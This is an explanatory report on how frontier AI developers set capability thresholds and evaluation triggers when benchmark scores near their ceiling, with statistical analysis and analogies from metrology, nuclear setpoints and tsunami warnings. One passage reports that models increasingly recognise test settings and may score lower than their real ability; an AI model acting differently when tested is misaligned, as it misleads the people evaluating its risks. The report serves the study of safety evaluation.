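# Setting capability triggers when AI benchmarks near their ceiling

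## Capability thresholds, triggers and benchmark saturation

A capability threshold is the level of real-world ability at which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model holds that the model needs stronger safeguards. The companies that train the most capable models publish their thresholds in documents that usually go by the name of frontier safety frameworks. Each threshold comes with a promise: once a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will guard it more closely against theft, restrict its use, or stop developing it until adequate protections exist. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first of these documents in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), and more than a dozen firms had followed by the middle of 2025. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic,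 Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.)

Nobody can directly observe a model crossing a capability threshold. A company cannot give its model to someone planning a poisoning to find out whether it helps, so it infers the answer from test scores, often on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. When models approach a benchmark's maximum score, their scores can barely rise however much their abilities grow, so a trigger based on the score becomes unreliable.

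### From a feared harm to a trigger

Threat modelling, which developers borrowed from cybersecurity and national security, maps how someone might use a model to cause harm. Analysts may start from a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and ask where a model would help, or they may start from what models can do and project how people could misuse those capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum thinks effective threat modelling usually does both, and lists expert surveys, forecasting studies and tabletop exercises among the tools for it.

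That work produces a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in a version the company has since replaced, defines one, CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic drew the line there because a model with this ability could greatly increase the number of people able to do such damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, covers substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

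A capability threshold described in words can't be scored automatically, so developers test models on proxy tasks. Google DeepMind's examples, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), include agent tasks, where a model with supporting software attempts activities that a real attack might require, and human uplift trials, where testers measure how far people get with a difficult or dangerous task when an AI system helps them. The same paper acknowledges that thresholds can be fairly abstract, which makes it hard to establish that a model has definitely reached one. More precise wording helps. For example, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) offers a possible cyberattack threshold, which a model reaches if it can run inside a network, write malicious code and move from machine to machine with a high probability that standard security software will miss it. Experts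 who review the results should then be able to agree on whether the model has reached the threshold.

The last step is the trigger, a test result set in advance at which the developer must act. (Anthropic's policy uses the word for the capability threshold itself, and some frameworks call the test result an alert threshold.) The test can measure something well short of the ability that matters, as Anthropic's policy on AI research shows. The lower of its two thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic planned to test first for an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks of 2 to 8 hours, and considered a model short of that checkpoint to be short of both thresholds. By the time a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would aim to have met or nearly met a stricter security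 standard, publish an update, and begin testing for the full thresholds.

Crossing a capability threshold can require anything from more testing to a halt in development. A model past CBRN-3 needed protections against misuse and against theft by non-state attackers. At "Critical", the top level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces the passage that sets this requirement.

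### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

How dangerous a model is depends partly on its capabilities, but also on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are, and the state of society's defences. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore separates capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. Older industries already have risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

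AI has no comparable record of accidents from which to estimate such figures. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is too much, then use risk models to estimate the level of capability at which risk would exceed that limit. The company would then rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. They also criticise companies for mostly asking whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and neglecting how likely that harm is. This can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences.

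The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes two other types of threshold. Compute thresholds are based on the computing power used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations as having systemic risk. Training compute is easy to measure, but better algorithms can produce a risky model with less of it, and a compute threshold also covers large models with only benign abilities. The Frontier Model Forum considers it at best a first filter. Outcome-based thresholds, which Meta adopted, start with a set of intolerable outcomes and the scenarios that lead to them, and testers assess whether the model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. Capability thresholds, a compromise between what is easy to measure and what matters, remain the most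 common type.

In its later report, the Frontier Model Forum divides thresholds by function. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could permit extreme harm if the developer released the model without additional safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" determines whether the developer may go ahead once safeguards are in place. Benchmark scores bear mostly on the enabling capability threshold, so a saturated benchmark mainly makes it harder to tell whether a model has crossed that threshold.

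Developers also use different baselines for judging a model's risk. Anthropic's 2025 policy compared a model's risk before safeguards with the world of 2023, while Meta counts only "net new" outcomes that existing tools, including other AI models, do not already make possible. Under Meta's approach, the same test score could trigger action one year but not the next if other developers' models improved in the meantime.

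### The ceiling of a test

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are also near the highest score the test appears to allow. If the scores cluster below that level, the paper calls this stagnation, and a better kind of model may still score clearly higher. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks studied, 29 showed high or very high saturation. However, the index used for that count measures only how closely the scores cluster, so some of the 29 may be stagnant rather than saturated.

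The web-hacking tasks in Anthropic's 2025 system card (the document that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 show saturation on a small scale. Opus 4 solved all eleven easy tasks and Sonnet 4 solved ten, so the easy tasks barely distinguished the models. Neither model solved either of the two hard tasks.

The highest score a model can achieve on a benchmark, its effective ceiling, is often below 100%. Suppose a test has 200 hacking tasks, and 10 of them are broken so that the scoring software rejects every correct solution. A perfect model would score 95%. If the best model so far scores 91%, the headroom (the distance from the best current score to the effective ceiling) is 4 points rather than 9. Real benchmarks have this defect too. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, which found that many of the tasks that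 models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. Akhtar and colleagues also found documented quality problems, from leaked questions to wrong answers, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied.

Suppose further that a model at the capability threshold would score 85% on the invented test, and that the developer sets the trigger at 60%. The 25-point gap is the safety margin. Developers also express margins in other units. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* mentions months of calendar time and "effective compute", a measure of training compute that also counts gains from better methods. Whatever the unit, the 85% is uncertain, because nobody has a model known to be dangerous on which to run the test.

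### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

A low score can be evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a high score can be evidence that it has one, but these inferences need different tests.

To rule an ability out, testers look for something that any dangerous model would have to be able to do. One example from the same system card is a set of nine "pwn" challenges, which involve breaking into insecure software on a remote server. Anthropic called them effective rule-out evaluations because consistent success on them is probably a minimum requirement for giving meaningful help in cyber operations. Real systems run more complex software, update quickly and resist repeated attempts. Claude Opus 4 solved five of the nine challenges but neither of the two hard ones, which counted as some evidence that it could not give such help. Solving all nine would not have shown that it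 could, because the challenges don't test everything a real attack requires.

Showing that a model has a dangerous ability requires a test that only a dangerous model could do well on, or one so similar to the dangerous act that success more or less amounts to having the ability. An uplift trial would come close if novices with a model's help regularly completed a dangerous procedure and novices without it did not. Anthropic considered its four network challenges, which simulate an attack across several machines, realistic enough that any success would be significant, and Claude Opus 4 solved two of them.

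A low score can rule out a capability only if the testers tried hard enough to elicit it. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, compute and fine-tuning to bring out the best a model can do. A model that fails a hacking task in one attempt without a command line may pass it in ten attempts with one. Weak elicitation therefore undermines a rule-out but not a rule-in, because a model that succeeds with little help has still shown the capability. A rule-out also becomes less reliable as elicitation methods improve. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would repeat its comprehensive tests once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation had accumulated, even if the model itself had not changed.

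When a benchmark saturates, it first loses its use for ruling out a dangerous capability. A score in the middle of the scale shows that the model can do at least this much and probably not much more. A score at the ceiling no longer gives that upper limit, which a rule-out depends on. A rule-in needs only the lower limit, so it can survive saturation, provided that the questions have not leaked into the model's training data and the hardest ones reach the capability threshold. Many tests are not that hard, and rule-out tests are especially unlikely to be, because they are designed to test minimum requirements. Models therefore reach the ceiling on rule-out tests early, and the developer cannot then say whether a model is dangerous or merely competent.

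Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not exclude that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Benchmark saturation is only one of the reasons testing may fail to rule out a capability. Bengio and colleagues also note that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, in which case even a low score may understate what a model can do.

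### Three failures near the ceiling and five answers

On the hypothetical test, where the effective ceiling is 95% and a dangerous model is expected to score 85%, a trigger can go wrong in three ways. A trigger set at 94% fires late, because a model can cross the capability threshold while its score rises only a few points and stays below the trigger. A trigger at 97% never fires, because broken tasks keep even a perfect model from scoring above 95%. A trigger at 60% avoids both problems but may fire falsely if the 85% estimate was wrong and harmless models can solve most of the tasks, or if the questions have leaked. The company then pays for safeguards that the model did not need.

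In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum still listed as an open question how to determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. There are five main answers for models that score near a benchmark's ceiling.

One approach to benchmark saturation is to set the trigger far enough below the capability threshold that it fires while the test can still distinguish between models, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds. Another is to presume danger. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it. A third is to have experts weigh all the evidence instead of using a fixed score. Anthropic appears to have moved in that direction in February 2026, although the source for this, *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, is a second-hand summary of the system card for its model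 Claude Mythos Preview.

Other researchers would extend the scale, either with harder tests or by getting more information from existing ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) takes the second approach, using judges to compare pairs of transcripts from questions that the models already answer correctly. The remaining proposal is a limit on pretraining loss, the average error of a base model (one with only its initial training) in predicting held-out text or code. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity (the exponential of this loss) and other measurements, and stay within them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone.

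## What a score near the ceiling can and cannot show

A score at the ceiling sets a lower limit on a model's ability but no upper one. Statisticians call this right-censoring, which means that a value is known only to be at least a certain amount because the instrument reads no higher. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kg gives the same reading for everyone heavier than that. Scores slightly below the maximum have a milder form of the same problem, and simple statistics show how severe it is.

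### What a perfect score bounds

A perfect score is weaker evidence of a model's minimum ability than it suggests. Suppose a model solves all 40 tasks on a hacking test. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because a model that fails 2% of such tasks would solve 40 in a row about 45% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate p at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time. The chance of a perfect score on n independent tasks is (1−p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 40 tasks, this approximation gives 7.5% and the exact calculation gives 7.2%.

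The shortcut is called the rule of three. Drug researchers use it when a trial turns up no cases of a suspected side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. Smaller tests need the exact formula. For Claude Opus 4's perfect score on Anthropic's eleven easy web-hacking tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate is 24%, so the model could still fail almost one such task in four. Scoring 39 out of 40 instead of 40 raises the bound from 7% to 11%, which is too small a difference to justify ranking one model below another.

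The usual error bars on benchmark scores hide this uncertainty. The standard formula, √(s(1−s)/n) for a score s on n questions, gives a standard error of zero when s is 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 small test results, each with a true accuracy set in advance. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower on smaller tests. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that is more reliable near 0% and 100%. If every accuracy is treated as equally likely at the start, the Bayesian upper bound on the failure rate after 40 correct answers out of 40 is 7.0%, close to the result from the rule of three.

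All these bounds assume that the tasks are independent. If the 40 hacking tasks were eight groups of five near-copies, a model that could do one task in a group could do the other four. The test would amount to eight tasks, and the upper bound would be 31%. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the usual correction for grouped questions gave unreliable intervals on small tests.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to tests where a clean result means that the model produced no harmful output. The paper calculates that a tester needs 458 independent prompts before a clean run favours a harmful-output rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1% by ten to one. By the same formula, a clean run on 40 tasks favours the lower rate by only about 1.2 to one. One model can therefore fail twice as often as another, and both can still get a perfect score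 on a small test.

The bound also applies only to tasks like those on the test. It is calculated from the number of failures in a sample, and a sample without hard tasks provides no evidence about performance on them. For example, a 7% bound on the failure rate for simple break-ins is compatible with any success rate against a well-defended network. Kaur's conditions for any safety claim include that the test inputs represent real use and that good results carry over to inputs outside the test.

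### How information about ability runs out

To compare results on easy and hard tasks, educational testers use item response models, which place test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. A common version, the two-parameter logistic model, gives the chance of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) scores language models with this model instead of plain accuracy, which counts every question the same.

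The formula shows why success on easy tasks is weak evidence of success on hard ones. If a = 1, a model whose ability is 5 units above the difficulty of the 40 hacking tasks has a 76% chance of a perfect score, and a model 8 units above has a 99% chance. A developer will probably see 40 out of 40 from either model. On tasks 6 units harder, the first model would succeed 27% of the time and the second 88%.

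The usual method of estimating ability, which picks the value of θ that makes the observed answers most probable, also fails for a perfect score. When every answer is correct, that probability keeps rising with θ and never peaks. *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT* illustrates this with a two-question test. Adding questions of the same difficulty raises the lower limit on ability but doesn't create an upper one.

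Exam boards have to report a finite number for a perfect score, so they adopt a convention. One that Wright (1998) describes in *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* treats a perfect score as half a point short of perfect. On 40 equally hard questions, this puts the test-taker about 0.7 units above someone who missed one. (Wright's own rule of thumb is a step of 1 to 1.2 units.) Such conventions rest on the assumption that the test was chosen to suit the test-taker, whose true ability should therefore lie only slightly beyond its range. That is reasonable for a school that chooses tests to fit its pupils. But a developer that runs last year's test on this year's model can't assume the test still fits, and the convention would give the same small step however far the model had advanced.

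Scores below 100% allow an estimate, but its precision falls quickly as the score nears 100%. In the logistic model, one question provides a²P(1−P) of information about ability. Winsteps' *Information*, a help page for software that fits a simpler related model, explains that the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information from all the questions. The table shows the results for a test whose questions are all equally difficult, with a = 1.

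| Expected score | Expected score after a one-unit gain in ability | Information per question | Standard error compared with a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 90% | 96% | 0.09 | 1.7 times |
| 98% | 99.3% | 0.02 | 3.6 times |

The same gain in ability raises a score by 23 points in the middle of the scale but by little more than one point near the top. On the 40-task hacking test, a model that starts at 98% would be expected to complete 39.7 tasks instead of 39.2. Each question provides about a thirteenth as much information at 98% as at 50%, so a developer would need about thirteen times as many questions to estimate ability equally well. A similar loss of information contributes to the wide intervals around the strongest models' results at METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task a model can complete.

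More discriminating questions of the same difficulty don't solve this. Doubling the discrimination parameter *a* quadruples a question's information at the midpoint, but it also narrows the range of abilities over which the question is useful. For a model that answers the original question correctly 98% of the time, the question with doubled *a* provides less than a tenth as much information as the original.

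Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which makes the overall score harder to interpret. If a model correctly answers 98% of 180 easy questions and half of 20 hard ones, it scores about 93%, but the hard questions provide almost 60% of the information about its ability. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes this as a general pattern, in which models get nearly all the easy questions right and only the hard minority still distinguishes between them. A score of 93% can therefore be fairly informative or almost useless, depending on which questions the model missed.

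### A trigger above the effective ceiling

Sometimes the remaining 7% is mostly mistakes in the test. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 30 of 500 questions, or 6%, which puts the effective ceiling at 470, or 94%. To set off a trigger at 95%, a perfect model would need 475, so it would have to match at least five of the wrong answers by accident. If it had a one-in-twenty chance of matching each one, perhaps because some of the questions are ambiguous, it would set off the trigger less than 2% of the time.

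A less able model could set off a trigger placed above 94% more easily than a more able one. If the questions and answer key had leaked into its training data, it could reach that score by reproducing the key's wrong answers along with the right ones. Such a trigger would respond to memorisation and miss the ability it was supposed to detect.

The 6% is realistic. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) examined a sample from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. A perfect model might score slightly above 93.5%, because some of those questions are unclear or have several correct answers, and the model could happen to choose the answer in the key. The paper also treats good performance on questions with wrong answer keys as possible evidence of memorisation.

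Errors can cluster in the subject a developer cares about. In MMLU's virology section, 57% of the questions examined had some kind of error, and about a third had a wrong answer in the key, so a model that answered every question correctly could not score much above 67%. A biological-weapons trigger set at 70% on those questions would be above the effective ceiling, even though it would look cautious.

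Wrong keys also reduce a test's precision well before any model reaches the ceiling. On the 500-question test, a model that answers 98% of the sound questions correctly misses about nine of them, plus the 30 with wrong keys, so the wrong keys cause about three-quarters of its failures. If the developer doesn't know which keys are wrong, each question carries about a forty-seventh of the information it carries in the middle of the scale, compared with a thirteenth on a test without errors. The developer can correct for this only after someone has checked the questions, as auditors have done for several benchmarks.

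### Saturation and stagnation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues studied saturation in 60 benchmarks, most of them drawn from the reports that major developers published with their models between 2022 and 2025. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and top five scores.

The paper's saturation index compares the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the noise expected in that gap. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and SE is the standard error of their difference, the normalised gap is R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and the index is exp(−R²). An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. The paper labels an index of at least 0.7 "high" and one of at least 0.9 "very high".

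On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The gap is one percentage point and the standard error is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92, which counts as very high saturation.

That standard error is large for a test with 500 questions because the formula uses the square root of the number of questions, not the number itself. Akhtar and colleagues did this so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. If all 500 questions are counted, the standard error on Math-500 falls to 0.7 points and the index falls to 0.14, which is "low" on the paper's scale, even though the gap still isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. In the paper's sensitivity check, counting every question barely changed the order of the 60 benchmarks, but only 18% of them kept the same label. The ranking is therefore more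 trustworthy than the headline count of 29 saturated benchmarks, 14 of them in the "very high" category.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly due to how the index is calculated. More questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap.

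Among the design choices, careful curation has the best support. Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age. Several popular safeguards made no clear difference:

- Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, though the sample included only four private ones, too few to show much either way.
- Tests with open-ended answers did no better than multiple-choice tests.
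- Avoiding templated questions didn't help measurably.
- Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also younger, at 33 months on average against 49.

The paper also recommends updating benchmarks regularly with new questions, but its own cases give this mixed support. LiveBench, which adds questions regularly to limit leaks, had an index of 0.99, and LiveCodeBench, a coding test that also changes over time, had an index of 0.77.

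LiveBench is also a good example of stagnation. Its top five models score within about one point of each other, at only around 79%. The index misses this because it uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, sensibly concludes that no single raw score marks the point of saturation.

Scores can bunch together well below a benchmark's ceiling. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, report that the top ten agents on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified each solved 76% to 80% of the tasks in April 2026. On the leaderboard of 1 September, no two of the top ten had significantly different scores, yet together the ten solved 91% of the tasks. Some of those solutions were probably wrong, since stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing answers. Still,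 an agent with the combined skills of all ten would probably score well above each of them.

A trigger set above current scores may never fire if the test is saturated. If scores have only stagnated, the trigger may still work well, but there is a danger that the developer mistakes the plateau for a limit. If a new kind of model, such as one that reasons at length or uses tools, then breaks the plateau, a single release may pass both the trigger and the capability threshold.

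### Why human performance is not the ceiling

Akhtar and colleagues reject human performance as the top of the scale because human baselines are often missing or measured inconsistently, and because a test can still detect differences between models that have all passed the human level.

A test can hide differences between models if its scoring stops at the human level. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which entrants look for the best solution they can find to an optimisation problem, so there is always room to improve. Dong and colleagues rescored 145 models as pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten became statistically indistinguishable. When scored by their contest results, the same ten models fell into three distinct groups. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, but the pass-or-fail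 scores did not show by how much.

The pass mark here hides how far a result exceeds it on each task, so a benchmark can lose information even when the total score is below the maximum. Dong and colleagues found the same effect in a small rerun of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a command line. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on passes and failures. On a task that required a faster program, all of their attempts passed, but the median speedup was 10.9-fold for Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two models. The rerun had only three attempts per model on each task, so it is better evidence about individual tasks than about which model is best overall.

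Measuring beyond the human level helps only where many models have reached it. On the tasks behind METR's measurements, just 3.7% of runs beat the human reference. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass-or-fail scoring still split the top ten models into four groups, while Dong and colleagues' continuous score split them into three.

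## Margins and out-of-range readings in other fields of measurement

Laboratories, power stations and warning centres have had to act on imperfect readings for much longer than AI developers. Metrology, the science of measurement, has rules for how far inside a limit a reading must fall before anyone relies on it. Engineers, seismologists and doctors have also learned, sometimes after serious harm, what can happen when the true value lies beyond an instrument's range.

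### Guard bands

Suppose a factory may discharge water containing at most 10 micrograms of mercury per litre, and a laboratory measures a sample at 9.9. Because the measurement is imprecise, the true concentration could easily be above 10. If the laboratory passes every sample that measures below 10, a sample that measures just under 10 has almost a 50% chance of exceeding the limit. Metrologists call this rule simple acceptance, or shared risk, because the producer and the customer share the consequences of mistakes.

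A guard band reduces the risk. The laboratory keeps the legal limit (the "tolerance limit") but passes only samples that read below a stricter acceptance limit, and the guard band is the gap between the two. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the standard guide to such decisions, usually sets the gap as a multiple of the expanded uncertainty, U. This is twice the standard uncertainty of the measurement, so the true value should lie within U of the reading about 95% of the time. (OIML is the International Organization of Legal Metrology.)

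If the standard uncertainty in the mercury example is 0.5, U is 1. With a guard band equal to U, the acceptance limit is 10 − 1 = 9. A sample that reads 9 is two standard uncertainties below the legal limit. If errors are normally distributed, the chance that its true value is above 10 is 2.3%, and the chance is smaller for samples with lower readings.

*Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), published by ILAC, the global association of laboratory accreditation bodies, gives the risk for bands of several widths. It lists 2.5% for a band of U, which is the share left on each side when an interval covers exactly 95%.

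| Guard band | Acceptance limit in the mercury example | Highest chance that an accepted sample breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50% |
| 0.83 U | 9.17 | 5% |
| U | 9 | 2.5% |
| 1.5 U | 8.5 | 0.16% |
| 3 U | 7 | 1 in a million |

A wider band causes more good samples to fail. With a band of U, a sample that reads 9.4 fails, although there is an 88% chance that it is within the legal limit. With a given instrument, a laboratory can reduce one kind of error, passing bad samples or failing good ones, only by increasing the other.

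Whether the band belongs above or below the limit depends on which error matters more. Police want to be sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a fine, so they put the band above the limit. In OIML's example, a radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% of the measured speed. To be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h, the police need a reading of at least 100/(1 − 0.02 × 3.09), or about 107 km/h. An AI developer that waits for clear evidence of danger before adding safeguards is following the speeding rule, while one that sets its trigger below the capability threshold is following the mercury rule.

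ILAC expects laboratories and customers to agree on the rule before anyone takes a measurement, because the same reading can pass with one guard band and fail with a wider one. They may also agree on more than two outcomes. In the mercury example, a reading between 9 and 10 could count as a "conditional pass" and one between 10 and 11 as a "conditional fail". These labels describe the uncertainty better than a plain pass or fail, but they don't determine what to do with the water.

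ILAC warns that a rule with an average 2% chance of false acceptance across all the instruments a laboratory checks may still carry a risk of nearly 50% for an instrument that only just passes. The average is a reasonable guide for a manufacturer whose products rarely come close to the limit, but a poor one for AI developers if each generation of models comes closer to a capability threshold than the last.

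### Reactor trip setpoints

Nuclear engineers build up their margin in steps. A reactor "trips", or shuts down automatically, when a measured quantity such as pressure or power reaches a setpoint. US regulations require a setpoint at which the automatic action will correct the problem before the plant exceeds a safety limit. In *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts a method from the International Society of Automation for choosing the setpoint.

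Designers work backwards from the safety limit. Pressure can keep rising briefly after a trip begins, so the safety analysis assumes that the trip starts at a lower value, the analytical limit. The instrument may also read too low, so designers subtract an allowance for its total error from the analytical limit to get the limiting trip setpoint.

The error allowance must cover 95% of the possible errors with 95% confidence. The confidence requirement exists because engineers estimate the spread of errors from a limited number of readings, and a small sample could make an instrument look more consistent than it is. If they have too few data for a statistical estimate, they must choose a figure large enough to bound the error and document their reasons.

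Suppose the analytical limit for pressure is 170 bar. The sensor has a random error of up to 1.2 bar, its calibration may drift by 0.5 bar between checks, and heat during an accident would make it read 0.7 bar too low. Independent random errors rarely all reach their maximum in the same direction, so engineers can combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The heat error always lowers the reading, so they add it in full. The total is √(1.2² + 0.5²) + 0.7 = 2 bar, so the setpoint is 168 bar.

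Engineers have disagreed about how to estimate drift. In the NRC's example, a manufacturer specifies a drift of 0.25% of an instrument's span over six months, but the plant calibrates it only every 24 months. If the drift continues in one direction, it reaches 1%. If each six-month change is independent, the square-root method gives 0.5%. On an instrument with a span of 100 bar, the larger estimate would lower the setpoint from 168 to 167.7 bar. Commenters on a draft of the NRC guidance defended the square-root method and argued that extrapolating from short intervals to much longer ones can overstate the error.

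These rules followed repeated failures, and plants reported setpoint drift so often that the regulator took it up as a general safety issue, as the NRC's *Issue 3* recounts. ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2000) gives too small a margin as the most common reason setpoints drifted out of compliance. Some plants had set the trip exactly at the permitted limit, with no allowance for error. Others had set it so close to the end of the instrument's range that drift carried the setpoint off the scale, and the trip could no longer work. A benchmark trigger set above the effective ceiling would also fail to work. The preface to the 2018 version of the ISA document still gives insufficient margin as the main cause of drift out of compliance.

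A setpoint also needs some distance from normal operation, or the reactor will shut down unnecessarily. One US plant's technical specifications, held by the NRC, set the high-power trip at 109.0% of indicated full power when all the coolant pumps are running.

At each periodic test, technicians record the value at which the instrument actually triggers a trip. If this "as-found" value is outside a set band, they must immediately evaluate whether the instrument is working properly before they return it to service. The band has an upper and a lower limit, so they must also evaluate an instrument that trips too early. Engineers should err towards a large error allowance when they choose the setpoint, but towards a narrow band when they check it, because a wide band could hide a failing instrument.

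### The Tohoku earthquake

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the Pacific coast of northeastern Japan. It was the country's largest since instrumental records began, and the disaster left around 20,000 people dead or missing. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first tsunami warning three minutes after the earthquake, based on an estimated magnitude of 7.9. On the moment magnitude scale, which seismologists use for the final size of large earthquakes, a 9.0 earthquake releases about 45 times as much energy as a 7.9. The agency gives its own account of what went wrong in *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013).

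The agency uses a faster scale for first warnings because a tsunami can reach the Japanese coast within minutes. That scale depends on the strongest shaking with a period of up to about five seconds. Earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more produce larger slow waves than smaller earthquakes, but their fast waves are almost the same size. The scale therefore levels off, much as a benchmark score does near its ceiling.

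Nothing in the 7.9 estimate showed that the scale had levelled off. Researchers had expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that region, so the agency considered the estimate sound. It then selected a forecast from a database of more than 100,000 simulated tsunamis, a system described in *First Results of the 2011 Off the Pacific Coast of Tohoku Earthquake* (2011). The system worked as designed, but the magnitude it used was far too low.

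| Warning | Miyagi | Iwate | Fukushima | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:49, heights at 14:50 | 6 m | 3 m | 3 m | Magnitude of 7.9 |
| 15:14 | Over 10 m | 6 m | 6 m | Rapid rise in sea level at an offshore buoy |
| 15:30, heights at 15:31 | Over 10 m | Over 10 m | Over 10 m | Buoys and coastal tide gauges |

The agency's backup method also failed. It normally calculates a moment magnitude about 15 minutes after an earthquake from instruments that record slow waves, but the shaking was so strong that most of those instruments in Japan went off the scale. The agency obtained a magnitude of 8.8 from seismometers around the world about 50 minutes after the earthquake, when it had already raised its warnings. It had first raised them at 28 minutes, based on direct measurements of the sea from a buoy about 10 km offshore.

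Many tide gauges also failed to record the waves' full height. At Ofunato, the gauge recorded 8.0 metres before the data stopped, so the agency could report only "8.0 metres or higher", a right-censored reading. A later survey around the gauge found traces of waves up to 16 metres high.

The agency thinks the low forecasts may have led some people to believe the sea walls would hold. It also suspects that early reports of small waves, such as one of 0.2 metres, delayed or interrupted evacuations. Akira Nagai, a senior official at the agency, was more direct, admitting that the mistaken forecast "led to a slow evacuation" (Cyranoski, *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates*).

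Since 7 March 2013, the agency has quickly checked whether its first magnitude estimate may be too low. One check uses waves over a wider range of periods, and would have given a magnitude of 8.8 within 140 seconds in 2011. Another uses the size of the area that shook strongly. If a check suggests an underestimate, the agency bases its warning on the largest fault rupture expected in the area or on a maximum magnitude set in advance. It then describes the expected tsunami as "Huge" or "High" instead of giving a height in metres, and may compare it to the 2011 disaster. About 15 minutes after the earthquake, it replaces those words with numbers from a better analysis.

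The agency starts from the worst case because an earthquake can cut off the electricity, and people may then hear only the first warning and act on it. For similar reasons, the agency no longer publishes the exact height of small early waves while a major warning is in force. It announces only that it is "currently observing" until the sea has risen by more than a metre. It also installed 80 seismometers that can record slow waves from a huge earthquake without going off the scale.

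### Blank readings and falsely low ones

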